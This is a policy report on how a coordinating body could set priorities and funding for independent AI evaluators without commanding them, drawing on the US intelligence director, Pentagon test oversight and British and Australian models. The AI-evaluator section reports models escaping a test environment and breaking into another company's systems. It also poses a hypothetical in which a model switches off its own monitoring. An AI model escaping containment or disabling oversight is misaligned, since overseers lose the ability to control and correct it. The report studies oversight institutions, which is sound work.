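# How to coordinate independent AI evaluators without commanding them

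## Who evaluates AI systems, and what a coordinator could control

An AI evaluation is a test meant to find out what an AI model can do, how it behaves and what harm it might cause. Some evaluations also check whether the safety practices of the company that built the model work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) names three common methods: red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to make it misbehave; capability benchmarking, in which they score it on a set of tasks; and risk assessment within a single field, such as biology.

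Government institutes, an intelligence agency, private research groups and hired auditors all evaluate the same small set of advanced models, and no single body directs them. A coordinating body could set their priorities and fund their work while leaving the tests and findings to them, much as the US Director of National Intelligence (DNI) sets priorities and builds a budget for intelligence agencies that mostly answer to other departments. The coordinator would then see the whole field without gaining the power to dictate results. However, its control over money and priorities might also give it influence over how the tests are done.

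In a typical cyber evaluation, the evaluator builds a simulated company network, hides a file on it, connects the model to ordinary hacking tools and tells it to fetch the file. The evaluator repeats the run many times and counts the successes. A high score is fairly easy to interpret, but a low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, that its safety training made it refuse, or that the evaluator gave it poor tools and too little time. Telling these apart takes more runs, more computing power and often a different version of the model, which only the developer can supply.

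### The evaluators

The main civilian evaluator in the United States is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its mission towards competitiveness and foreign threats. It was renamed again in 2026, after President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", and NIST's page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers rather than regulating them, and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack, biological misuse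 and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* adds that developers often hand over versions with reduced safety guardrails, which keeps refusals from interfering with the tests.

Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), prioritizes misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society such as the manipulation of beliefs, and autonomous systems, meaning models that can carry out long sequences of actions without a person guiding them.

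The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence and code-breaking, gained a role in AI evaluation through an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order requires federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the NSA's director determines which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence. The government may be stricter in practice. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, though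 he named none.

Outside government, the best-known evaluators are research groups. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies how far AI agents can work on their own and what risks follow. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive the people overseeing them. SecureBio tests for biological risk. Outside evaluators have done most of this work through an API, a remote connection for sending prompts and receiving answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent exceptions. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's models had escaped a test environment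 and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Commercial firms make up the rest. The data company Scale AI has tested models under an agreement with the US institute, and Anthropic set up an evaluation practice with the consultancy Accenture in 2026. Demand will grow because an Illinois law of July 2026 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, and other states have begun to designate private evaluators as independent verification organisations (IVOs).

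These evaluators need different kinds of access from a developer, which Charnock and colleagues sort into infrastructure, staff and documents. A biological evaluator can do a lot with remote access to a version of the model that does not refuse requests. An evaluator of loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and resists correction, also wants to read the logs of the developer's own agents and examine the systems that monitor them. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its safety rules may need interviews and incident reports more than the model. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, an August 2026 report named after the NSA's deputy director, mentions that the agency could use a service hosted by the company or a copy inside a government-controlled environment.

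### The coordination problem

With so many evaluators and so few developers, some overlap is certain. UK AISI and CAISI both test for cyber and biological misuse. The overlap has caused open friction in Washington, where some officials thought the June order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A second test of the same risk can catch a mistake in the first, but nobody currently decides when a repeat is worth doing.

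Other risks get little attention. NIST's page doesn't list loss of control as a risk, while UK AISI covers it under autonomous systems. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside evaluators had hardly examined developers' internal monitoring and containment before AI agents got past both. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the field concentrates on catastrophic risks in the models themselves and neglects what happens when hospitals, employers or public agencies use those models.

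Results are also hard to compare. Evaluators may test a model with its guardrails on or off and allow an hour or a day per task, so two published percentages for "cyber capability" can measure different things. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government's AI institute asks evaluators to publish enough for others to judge a test's limits and, where feasible, repeat it, but no common authority requires them to.

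Shortages of qualified people, computing power and time make these problems worse. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, quotes a Georgetown University analyst who said that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff, and deadlines too short for confident conclusions. Every duplicated test therefore uses people and model access that could have gone to testing for a risk not yet covered.

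Developers already do much of the coordination. According to Kalkar and colleagues, they largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. A new coordinating body would have to take some of those decisions away from developers, and it would need to choose carefully which ones.

### Six powers over an evaluator

Adan and colleagues divide control of an evaluation into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what evaluators test, how they score it and how they interpret the results. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, model access, data and money the evaluation needs. Different people often hold the two. In a joint exercise by government institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the United Kingdom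 led the testing; there is no record of Kenya running a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises, evaluators who had design authority but not infrastructure authority were at most partially independent. The sample is small and the coding relies on published documents, but the finding suggests that writing its own tests is not enough to make an evaluator independent.

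A finer division, into the six powers below, is more useful to a coordinator. Somebody has to hold each power, but the same body doesn't have to hold them all.

| Power | What its holder decides | Who holds it if the coordinator has "priorities and funding only" |
|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | Which risks and which models come first | The coordinator |
| Allocating money | How much each evaluator can spend, and on what | The coordinator |
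| Granting model access | Which version an evaluator sees, for how long, with which logs and staff | Nobody named; in practice the developer |
| Fixing methods | Which tests to run, how to run and score them, what the scores mean | The evaluator |
| Releasing results | Who reads the findings, when, and with what removed | Nobody named |
| Appointing or removing leaders | Who runs the evaluator, and for how long | Nobody named |

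Existing arrangements already split these powers among different parties. Under its agreement with the US institute, Scale AI explained, the government would create benchmarks, an independent company would run them, and the developer would choose whether to share its results with the government. The law can also require developers to give access. Draft European rules would let the European Commission demand model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a developer's own employees have, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2026) comment on the draft. The department that formally houses an evaluator may not control its appointments. In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only days in the job. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White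 House* reported that the White House planned to bring three senior CAISI officials under its own science and cyber chiefs.

Operational command is the power to direct an evaluator's daily work, including its staff, its choice of tests, how the tests are run and what it concludes. In the table's terms, it combines day-to-day power over methods with the right to give orders to the testers. A coordinator that controls only priorities and funding does not have it. But the formula does not cover access, release or appointments, and power over any of these can substitute for command. A coordinator that can dismiss an evaluator's director hardly needs the right to choose tests, because the director will ask which ones it wants. A coordinator that decides whether a report is published can suppress its conclusions without changing them. White House officials used a power of this kind in June 2026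 when they told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

Funding can also become a form of command if it pays for narrowly defined tasks. An evaluator with an annual grant for work on biological risk can choose its own methods, but one paid to run a named test forty times and score it in a specified way cannot.

### Independent from whom

Adan and colleagues define independence as an evaluator's ability to choose its methods, reach its conclusions and report them without undue influence. Their definition covers influence from the developer whose system is being tested and from whoever supplies the infrastructure. A coordinator that pays for staff and computing power is one of those suppliers. The definition does not name the government of the day, though it can exert the strongest influence of the three.

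An evaluator can be independent in one way and not in another. CAISI does not depend on developers' fees, but the White House could remove its head within days. A commercial auditor does not answer to a minister, but it depends on the developer that hires it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes the conflict of interest when an evaluator sells services to the companies it assesses. A non-profit funded by charitable grants may avoid both ties and still fear losing access to the next model if it publishes a harsh report. Money from a coordinator could make all of these evaluators less dependent on developers, but they would then depend on the coordinator. If the coordinator is a government office, they may lose financial and political independence together.

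For a more concrete test than "undue influence" there is AEF-1, a standard that Stosz and colleagues wrote in 2025 and that evaluators have put forward through their association, the AI Evaluator Forum. It lays down minimum operating conditions for an independent evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, the evaluator needs

- technical access, which means at least the freedom to put any query to the model and ideally a view of its internal workings;
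- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

The standard also covers pay that depends on the outcome and recusal, the duty of people with a conflict of interest to step aside. It is strict enough that METR and Redwood's six-day inquiry at OpenAI fails the first condition, because the investigators could not query the model at the centre of the incident. The inquiry was urgent and not a planned evaluation, but readers of its findings should still know about this limitation.

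AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues add that the evaluating institution must be able to continue its work from one year to the next. This condition matters when there is a coordinator, because the coordinator could help an evaluator satisfy AEF-1 on every model it tests and then shut the evaluator down by withdrawing its budget.

### A hundred million dollars and thirty days

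Suppose a coordinator has $100 million a year and three evaluators, one each for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It gives each evaluator $30 million and keeps $10 million in reserve. Its top priority for the year is loss of control. A developer then announces that it will release a new model in 30 days.

The coordinator can act quickly on the first day because it can make the first decisions itself. It asks all three evaluators to test the model and moves 3 million from the reserve to the loss-of-control evaluator for extra computing power.

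The developer then decides what each evaluator can access. It offers all three a remote connection, gives only the cyber evaluator the version without guardrails, and refuses to show anyone the logs of its internal agents. The evaluator with the highest priority and the extra 3 million now has the least to examine. The coordinator can protest, but it can do nothing more unless a law or contract gives it a right to those logs.

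By the end of the first week, the cyber and loss-of-control evaluators have both planned to test whether the model can break out of a sealed computer environment. A commander would assign the test to one of them and lend it the other's engineers. The coordinator can only point out the overlap or say that it will pay for the test once, in which case its funding decision also determines how the testing is done.

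On day 20, the loss-of-control evaluator finds that the model switched off its own monitoring in 6 of 200 runs. It asks for two more weeks to find out why, but the developer, which sets the release date, refuses. The evaluator then wants to publish what it has. The developer claims a right under the access agreement to remove confidential passages, a security official wants the whole report classified, and the coordinator prefers to wait for a joint summary from all three evaluators. A rule that the coordinator controls "priorities and funding only" doesn't resolve these disputes, or the one a month later when a minister embarrassed by the report wants the evaluator's director removed.

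The parties could settle these points before any model arrives. The coordinator could negotiate one access agreement for all three evaluators. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI's agreements of May 2026 similarly let evaluators from other agencies take part through an interagency taskforce. For publication, Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and says whether a redaction affects its conclusions. A fixed term for the director, with removal only for stated causes, would protect the evaluator from both the minister and the coordinator, but it would also make a bad director hard to replace.

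## Setting priorities and budgets: the US Director of National Intelligence

The United States has coordinated its intelligence agencies mainly through priorities and money since April 2005, when John Negroponte took office as the first Director of National Intelligence (DNI). The DNI oversees 18 organisations that together have about 200,000 staff and contractors and spend more than $100 billion a year. Most of these organisations take orders from cabinet departments. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War), and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is part of the Department of Justice.

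### The case for steering without command

The people who built and ran the office defended it at length in a December 2024 issue of the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. They are not impartial, and the editors acknowledge in the foreword that no critic contributed.

Their best argument is that the DNI can be neutral among the agencies because the DNI runs none of them. Before 2005 one official, the Director of Central Intelligence, ran the CIA, advised the president and was responsible for managing all the other agencies. The first two jobs took more than a working day, so the third suffered. Caryn Wagner, who managed the agencies' joint budget before and after the reform, recalls that the CIA could block almost any budget change it disliked by lobbying its own director, and that the other large agencies resented this. In her view, separating the jobs made the DNI "the honest broker"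 that the old director could never be. The U.S. Code now bars the DNI from heading the CIA or any other intelligence agency while in office.

The defenders also doubt that orders achieve much. In December 1998 George Tenet, who then held the combined post, wrote in a memo that the agencies were at war with Osama bin Laden and should spare no people or money. The 9/11 Commission later found that the memo had little effect on the CIA or anyone else. Tenet had full command of the CIA, so a lack of formal power cannot explain the weak response there. Negroponte, his successor Mike McConnell and his deputy Michael Hayden concluded from their own time in office that simply ordering an agency head to comply was unlikely to work. They got further by connecting people in different agencies who worked on the same problem.

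Such an office can also be small. The DNI's office has about 1,750 staff, less than 1 percent of the agencies' government workforce. Much of its influence comes from the president. When McConnell suggested he did not need to attend every morning briefing in the Oval Office, President George W. Bush replied that agency heads would respond to McConnell because they saw him there. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, still thinks visible presidential backing would strengthen the office more than any likely new law.

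The CIA issue credits this approach with a programme that rotates staff between agencies, a president's daily briefing that draws on analysts outside the CIA, and an early national effort on cybersecurity. None of its articles compares these results with what a stronger office might have done, and several contributors had wanted a stronger office. In the summer of 2004 Hayden (then head of the NSA), James Clapper (then head of the agency for maps and satellite imagery) and John McLaughlin (then acting head of the CIA) proposed placing their three agencies under the new director, with full authority over budgets and staff. The White House never responded. When they later argued for steering without command, they were therefore partly arguing for making the best of what Congress would accept.

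### What the departments kept in 2004

In its report of July 22, 2004, the 9/11 Commission blamed the failure to piece together warnings of the attacks mainly on weak central management, and proposed a national intelligence director with stronger powers over money and personnel. President Bush endorsed the idea on August 2 but committed to little more than a coordinator. Secretary of State Colin Powell, who had stood beside him at the announcement, called McLaughlin afterwards and angrily asked what it meant.

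The Senate passed a strong version of the bill by 96 votes to 2. Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, feared that a powerful director would interfere with the intelligence reaching troops in Iraq. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Vice President Dick Cheney also had objections. Negotiators agreed on a text on the night of November 19, but the House adjourned the next day without a vote.

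In the CIA issue, Senator Susan Collins, the bill's lead author, describes the final bargain. On the evening of December 5, her counsel suggested adding that the bill would "respect and not abrogate" the defense secretary's authority. Her co-author, Joe Lieberman, approved the wording, Cheney took it to Hunter, and the two sides reached a deal that night. Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act on December 17.

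The final version of the clause, section 1018 of the act, protects the statutory responsibilities of every department with an intelligence agency. Collins believed that it took nothing away from the DNI. Hayden, McConnell and Negroponte found that department heads could use it to delay decisions by objecting to them. Both accounts are plausible, because the clause transfers no power but gives each department a legal argument against DNI requests it dislikes.

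Congress also turned down stronger designs. Some members wanted a Department of Intelligence that would take the NSA and the satellite agencies out of the Pentagon, but Hunter and the Pentagon's other allies blocked it. Another proposal was a single appropriation for all intelligence spending, which would have let the director move money between departments. That would have required publishing the total, which Bush opposed. Congress made the total public a few years later anyway. When Clapper became DNI, he tried to bring at least the Pentagon's share into one account, but the defense appropriations subcommittees refused, partly because they feared losing jurisdiction.

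The departments thus kept command for one substantive reason, which was that the NSA and the satellite agencies serve commanders in the field, who need to know whose orders apply during a war. The other reasons were political and concerned which committees and officials would lose control of a very large budget.

The DNI lacks clear command even over the CIA, which belongs to no department. The CIA director "reports through" the DNI, and both officials have authority over relations with foreign intelligence services. When Dennis Blair, the third DNI, asserted his authority in 2009, the White House sided with the CIA.

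### How priorities become budgets

Most of the DNI's powers are set out in section 3024 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*). The president sets the intelligence priorities. The DNI's office keeps them in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a ranked list that pairs subjects such as terrorism or nuclear weapons with the countries and groups involved.

The DNI's powers go beyond setting priorities and funding. Under section 3024, the DNI may also "manage and direct the tasking" of collection and analysis, and settle conflicts when two requests compete for the same equipment. Tasking means deciding which question an agency should work on. For example, the DNI can decide that a satellite should photograph one country's missile sites before another's, but the agency that operates the satellite decides who does the work and how. The president can suspend the tasking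 power, and the defense secretary can exercise part of it under plans agreed with the DNI.

Money follows a yearly cycle:

1. The DNI sends departments and agencies budget guidance based on the president's priorities.
2. The agencies and their departments reply with proposals.
3. The DNI uses these to "develop and determine" a single budget, the National Intelligence Program. The old director could only "facilitate" its development.
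4. The DNI presents this budget to the president, together with any comments from department heads, and Congress then votes the money.
5. The White House budget office (the Office of Management and Budget, or OMB) releases the money at the DNI's "exclusive direction", and the departments' finance officers pass it on. If one of them disobeys, the DNI has 15 days to tell the president and Congress.
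6. The DNI monitors the spending, with audits and evaluations.

The word "determine" gives the DNI the final say on the proposal, subject to the president and Congress. That authority doesn't cover all intelligence spending. For the 2026 fiscal year, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*, Congress gave the national programme $78.1 billion and the Pentagon put its separate military programme at $31 billion. The DNI only takes part in planning the military programme, and so doesn't control about 28 percent of the combined total. The 2027 requests are $82 billion for the national programme and $50 billion for the military one, which would raise that share to 38 percent.

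The Pentagon's agencies also have a second set of priorities to follow. The Department of War's *Department Official Details DOW's Intelligence, Security Priorities* reports that the department's intelligence chief presented four departmental priorities in testimony in April 2026, along with a budget request that combined departmental money with the national programme. An agency that prefers the department's priorities can do a good deal of work on them without the DNI's help.

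### Moving money and people during the year

The DNI has less power over money once the year has started. Under section 3024 of the U.S. Code, the DNI can move funds from one programme to another only if OMB approves, the new use has a higher priority and the transfer meets an emerging need or improves efficiency. The DNI must consult the department that loses the money. The total taken from any department or agency in a year must stay below $150 million and below 5 percent of its money in the national programme. No transfer may end an acquisition programme.

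For agencies with budgets below $3 billion, the 5 percent ceiling applies first, so an agency with $1 billion can lose just under $50 million. Above $3 billion, the fixed ceiling applies first, so an agency with $10 billion can lose less than 1.5 percent of its budget. The DNI can exceed both ceilings if the department head agrees, which gives the department a veto over any large transfer. The ceilings do not apply to next year's budget, so a DNI who wants a deeper cut can propose it there.

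The DNI also used to have some power to move staff. With OMB's approval, the DNI could send up to 100 staff to a newly created intelligence centre, or lend staff from one agency to another for up to two years. The procedures for these loans needed the departments' cooperation, so reluctant departments could delay the loans. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) repealed these powers in December 2025, along with the power to create new centres. The DNI can still set binding personnel policies, such as requiring service in more than one agency for promotion to certain posts.

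When an agency fails, the DNI can review what went wrong and recommend a remedy, including dismissals, but cannot fire anyone in the agency. If the agency's head refuses the recommendation, they must explain why to the congressional intelligence committees.

Congress may shrink the office further. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May 2026, would abolish several of the office's posts and units and the council that advises the DNI on the budget. It would authorise $568 million for the unclassified part of the DNI's management account, down from $679 million the year before. A smaller staff could make it harder for the DNI to check whether agencies have followed the guidance, even if the formal budget power stays the same.

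### One priority on its way to the FBI

After the September 11 attacks, reformers wanted the FBI to gather intelligence on threats inside the United States as well as investigate crimes. This gave the new DNI a clear priority in a department whose spending the old director had hardly tried to influence. Wagner, the national programme's first chief financial officer, describes in the CIA issue what happened when her office tried to fund this work.

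The DNI's staff wanted more money for an FBI intelligence capability that Wagner does not identify. The national programme had a fixed total, so the increase had to come from another part of it, almost certainly the Pentagon, which had most of the money. That meant moving funds between budgets overseen by different sections of OMB. Five sections oversee federal spending, three of them handle parts of the intelligence budget, and each has its own total to defend.

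The transfer appeared to succeed, but the final budgets increased funding for the intelligence capability without raising the FBI's overall total. The FBI had to fund the DNI's priority with money from its law enforcement work, which the DNI's staff had not intended and the FBI disliked. Wagner says this was the only time in her tenure that her office moved such money out of the defense side of the budget, and even then only "theoretically".

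The DNI's formal power got the priority into the right budget line, but it did not extend to the FBI's total budget. Clapper later dealt with part of this problem by having programme managers show him, before they finalised their budgets, how they had followed his guidance. He also signed an agreement with OMB and the FBI that let him review the FBI's budget before it became final. In 2022, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*, Congress added a duty to organise the national programme's activities, including the FBI's, so that the money can be traced.

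The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Programs, Management, and Enduring Issues* (2016) notes that secrecy limits what Congress and the public can learn about intelligence spending, so outsiders can rarely check accounts like Wagner's. Her account is one insider's recollection of one transfer, though it hardly flatters her own office.

Wagner faced a different problem when she moved to the Department of Homeland Security in 2010 as head of its intelligence office. Lawyers for the DNI held that money from the national programme could not pay for work on domestic terrorism without a foreign link. The FBI used its own departmental money instead, but Wagner's office had no other funding. It continued the work on a limited scale, and she now thinks it did too little. An agency with a single funder may be unable to work on a real risk because that funder is not allowed to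 pay for it. An AI evaluator funded only by a coordinator's grants would face the same danger.

### Central standards for AI, tests in the agencies

Congress has applied a similar division of labour to the AI that intelligence agencies use themselves. Section 3334m of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the DNI, in consultation with the agencies, to set minimum guidelines for evaluating the performance of AI models. The guidelines may specify

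- how agencies should monitor a model, and when they should retrain or retire it;
- what performance they should require from outside suppliers, and how contracts should enforce it;
- how to audit a model and what documents an auditor should receive;
- when to test whether an attacker could disable the model, corrupt it or extract private data from it.

The DNI also gives the agencies budget guidance on AI, and each agency names a senior official to lead its own AI work. The section does not create a central testing team.

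Avril Haines signed Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in January 2025, in her last days as DNI. It establishes a chief AI officer for all the agencies, who sets a common framework for managing risk and chairs a council of the agencies' own AI chiefs. This officer also chooses a central registry in which agencies must list their models. The agencies test and audit their own AI and decide how often to repeat the tests. An agency's AI chief must approve any use of attack techniques against the agency's systems, including for testing. An agency must give 30 days' notice if it expects to change a system in a way that could seriously disrupt another agency's work.

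The chief AI officer can add to the minimum practices, but an agency can waive them without permission and only has to report the waiver within three days. The officer therefore sees where agencies have departed from the standards but cannot stop them by withholding approval. This suits agencies with unusual missions, but it also lets the agency that wants to use a system decide whether to relax the rules for it.

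The division of labour is useful to an AI coordinator, but the agencies, unlike outside evaluators, are testing tools that they own or are thinking of buying. If a supplier refuses to provide documents, the agency can buy from someone else. CAISI and METR have no such bargaining power over a developer that is about to release a model to the public.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's intelligence coordinator, the Joint Intelligence Committee, has less power than the US Director of National Intelligence. It is a group of officials in the Cabinet Office, with no statute of its own. The heads of the three main agencies sit on it with senior officials from the departments that use intelligence. The committee agrees assessments for ministers and has traditionally drawn up a list of intelligence requirements for them to approve. Its chair has no power to direct an agency's operations. The Intelligence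 Services Act 1994 puts the operations of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) under the control of its Chief, and those of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, under the control of its Director. The Security Service Act 1989 does the same for MI5 and its Director-General. Ministers, not the committee, appoint all three heads and decide the agencies' budget.

Australia's Office of National Intelligence Act 2018 takes a middle course. The office's Director-General leads the country's intelligence agencies, advises the prime minister on them and can direct how they coordinate, but the office cannot direct an agency's operational activities. Under the act, nobody may direct the Director-General on the content or conclusions of the office's own assessments. The agencies' main budgets come through their ministers, although the office manages a smaller fund for joint projects.

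The Australian rule that nobody may dictate a conclusion is the most useful of these provisions for AI evaluation, because it specifies what needs protecting. An analyst under pressure would find it easier to rely on than section 3024, under which national intelligence "should be" independent of political considerations. An AI coordinator's charter could extend the Australian rule to every evaluator the coordinator funds.

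### The DNI's powers in the hands of an AI coordinator

Suppose the imaginary coordinator with $100 million and three evaluators had the DNI's powers.

| Power | What the DNI can do | What the AI coordinator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | Turn the president's priorities into guidance and tasking | Ask a particular evaluator to test a particular model for a particular risk |
| Allocating money | Determine the annual national budget; move small sums during the year | Set each evaluator's annual grant; make larger mid-year transfers only with consent |
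| Granting model access | See the intelligence that agencies have collected | See the evaluators' data and results, but not the developer's model or logs |
| Fixing methods | Set minimum standards | Require documentation and repeatable tests; leave the choice of tests to the evaluator |
| Releasing results | Set secrecy rules and decide who else receives national intelligence | Decide what to remove from a report and who may read it |
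| Appointing or removing leaders | Block some appointments; recommend dismissals | Object to a candidate or recommend a removal, with the final decision left to others |

In the earlier example, where each evaluator received $30 million, the limits on transfers would mean that the coordinator had to take less than $1.5 million from any one evaluator during the year unless that evaluator consented. Taking the maximum from both the cyber and biological evaluators would raise just under the $3 million that the coordinator gave the loss-of-control evaluator, so it would need its reserve to pay the full amount. The same limit would stop the coordinator from punishing an evaluator mid-year for an awkward finding. It would not prevent a cut in the next annual grant, so evaluators would also need funding for several years at a time.

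Tasking would help with the overlap in that example, because the coordinator could assign the escape question to one of the two evaluators without taking over the test.

The DNI's power over secrecy is a poor model, because intelligence reports mostly go to a small group of officials with security clearances, while many AI evaluations are useful only if customers, researchers and other governments can read them. The power over appointments also needs care, because a veto over candidates might exclude a director for being too independent as well as for being unqualified. Section 3041 of the same title requires department heads to get the DNI's agreement before they fill the top posts at the NSA and several other agencies. The DNI can dismiss only the DNI's own staff, including the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, who lost the post in 2025.

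The DNI also has a superior who can settle disputes, since all 18 organisations answer to the same president. Even the office's defenders say much of its authority comes from that relationship. METR does not answer to the president, and UK AISI answers to a different government. If either refused a request, the coordinator could withhold money, but an evaluator with charitable grants or its own public budget might not need it.

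The greatest difference between intelligence and AI evaluation is access. The NSA can intercept a foreign government's radio signals without its permission, but AI evaluators need the developer's permission, which the developer can withdraw if it dislikes a report. If a foreign government gets better at hiding things, the DNI can put more money into satellites or code-breaking. The AI coordinator could not use extra money to get logs that a developer refused to hand over. Setting priorities and budgets can work as well for AI as it does for intelligence only if evaluators have a right of access that the developer cannot end after a bad result.

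## Approving tests that others run: weapons testing and inspectors general

The armed services run the trials of new weapons. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) decides whether those trials are good enough and reports the results to Congress. The director does not command the testers and lacks the DNI's control of budgets. The US inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within, have a council that sets standards for their work and checks it but cannot order an audit. In 2025, the Trump administration cut the director's staff, dismissed inspectors general and withheld the council's money.

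### How DOT&E approves a test

An operational test is a field trial in which ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic combat conditions. Before that, engineers run developmental tests to see whether the design meets its specifications. A weapon can pass those and still fail in the field, for instance because its crew cannot repair it with the tools they carry.

Each service has its own command for operational testing. According to a history by the National Academies, these commands date from 1971, when Congress began requiring reports on test results and the Pentagon told the services to make their testers independent of both developers and eventual users. The Navy's command evaluates aircraft, ships, submarines and space systems for the Navy and the Marine Corps, as DVIDS's *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony* describes. But a test command still reports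 to the chief of its service, which may badly want the weapon being tested.

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to check these tests from outside the services. The Senate approved the office by 91 votes to 5. In an August 2026 letter quoted in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross traced Congress's decision to malfunctioning M-16 rifles in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

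Under section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapons programme goes through these steps:

1. The service prepares a test plan with a projected level of funding. Testing cannot begin until the director approves both in writing as adequate.
2. The director decides how many units of the weapon to buy for the tests.
3. The service's test command runs the trials. The manufacturer's employees may not take part, except in jobs they would also do in combat.
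4. The director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results show that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
5. Congress's defense committees receive the report in "precisely the same form" as the defense secretary, who may attach comments.
6. Only then may the Pentagon go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches that a factory makes while testing continues.

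The director can therefore stop an inadequate test but not a purchase. The law requires the director to report to Congress, but the report need not be favourable, so the Pentagon may buy a weapon that the director considers unsuitable. In urgent cases, the Pentagon may use a weapon or release procurement money before the director reports, and the report then follows as soon as practicable.

The programme developing the weapon pays for its tests. The programme's manager cannot save money by shrinking the trials, because the director must also approve the funding. Apart from this approval, the director only makes recommendations on test budgets, a much weaker power than the DNI's right to determine a budget.

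PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2026) reproduces the current text of Section 139, which protects the director's position. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the director at any time, but must give Congress the reasons. The director has access to all the Pentagon records and data the work requires, may send observers to any operational test, and may speak to the defense secretary without anyone's approval. The law bars the director from responsibility for developmental testing, so the office never has to judge its own work. The director's annual report is due by January 31. The services may comment on a draft, but if they miss the deadline, the director can issue the report without their comments.

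### The Osprey and the F-35

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The services planned to buy 458, most for the Marine Corps. The Navy's test command ran the operational evaluation under an approved plan from late 1999 to the summer of 2000. Its crews flew 522 sorties and about 800 hours. In April 2000, an Osprey crashed in Arizona and killed all 19 Marines on board.

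The Navy's testers concluded that the aircraft was effective and suitable. Philip Coyle, then the director, agreed that it was effective but reported in November 2000 that it was not suitable, mainly because it broke down too often and needed too much maintenance. He also called for more research on vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift, as had happened in Arizona. His public annual report repeated the findings.

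The Navy was due to decide on full production that December. On December 11 another Osprey crashed, killing four Marines, and the Pentagon postponed the decision. Engineers redesigned parts of the aircraft while the factory kept building about 11 a year. After a second evaluation in 2005, a later director found the Osprey effective and suitable. The Pentagon approved full production that September, almost five years late.

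Coyle's report probably did more to change the aircraft than to change the plan to buy it. The second crash alone might have caused the delay, and the planned total stayed at 458. But Congress would not have learned from a crash investigation how unreliable the Osprey was in everyday use, and the Navy's own testers had passed the aircraft.

The director's report on the F-35 fighter came too late to have much chance of preventing the purchase, though a poor result could still lead to repairs. Operational testing began in December 2018 and ended in September 2023 with 64 simulated missions. The director reported in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full production in March. By then the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had delivered more than 990 aircraft in batches that were officially low-rate. DOT&E's annual report for 2023 put the availability of the American F-35 fleet at about 51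 percent, against a target of 65 percent.

### The cuts of 2025 and the closing of the reports

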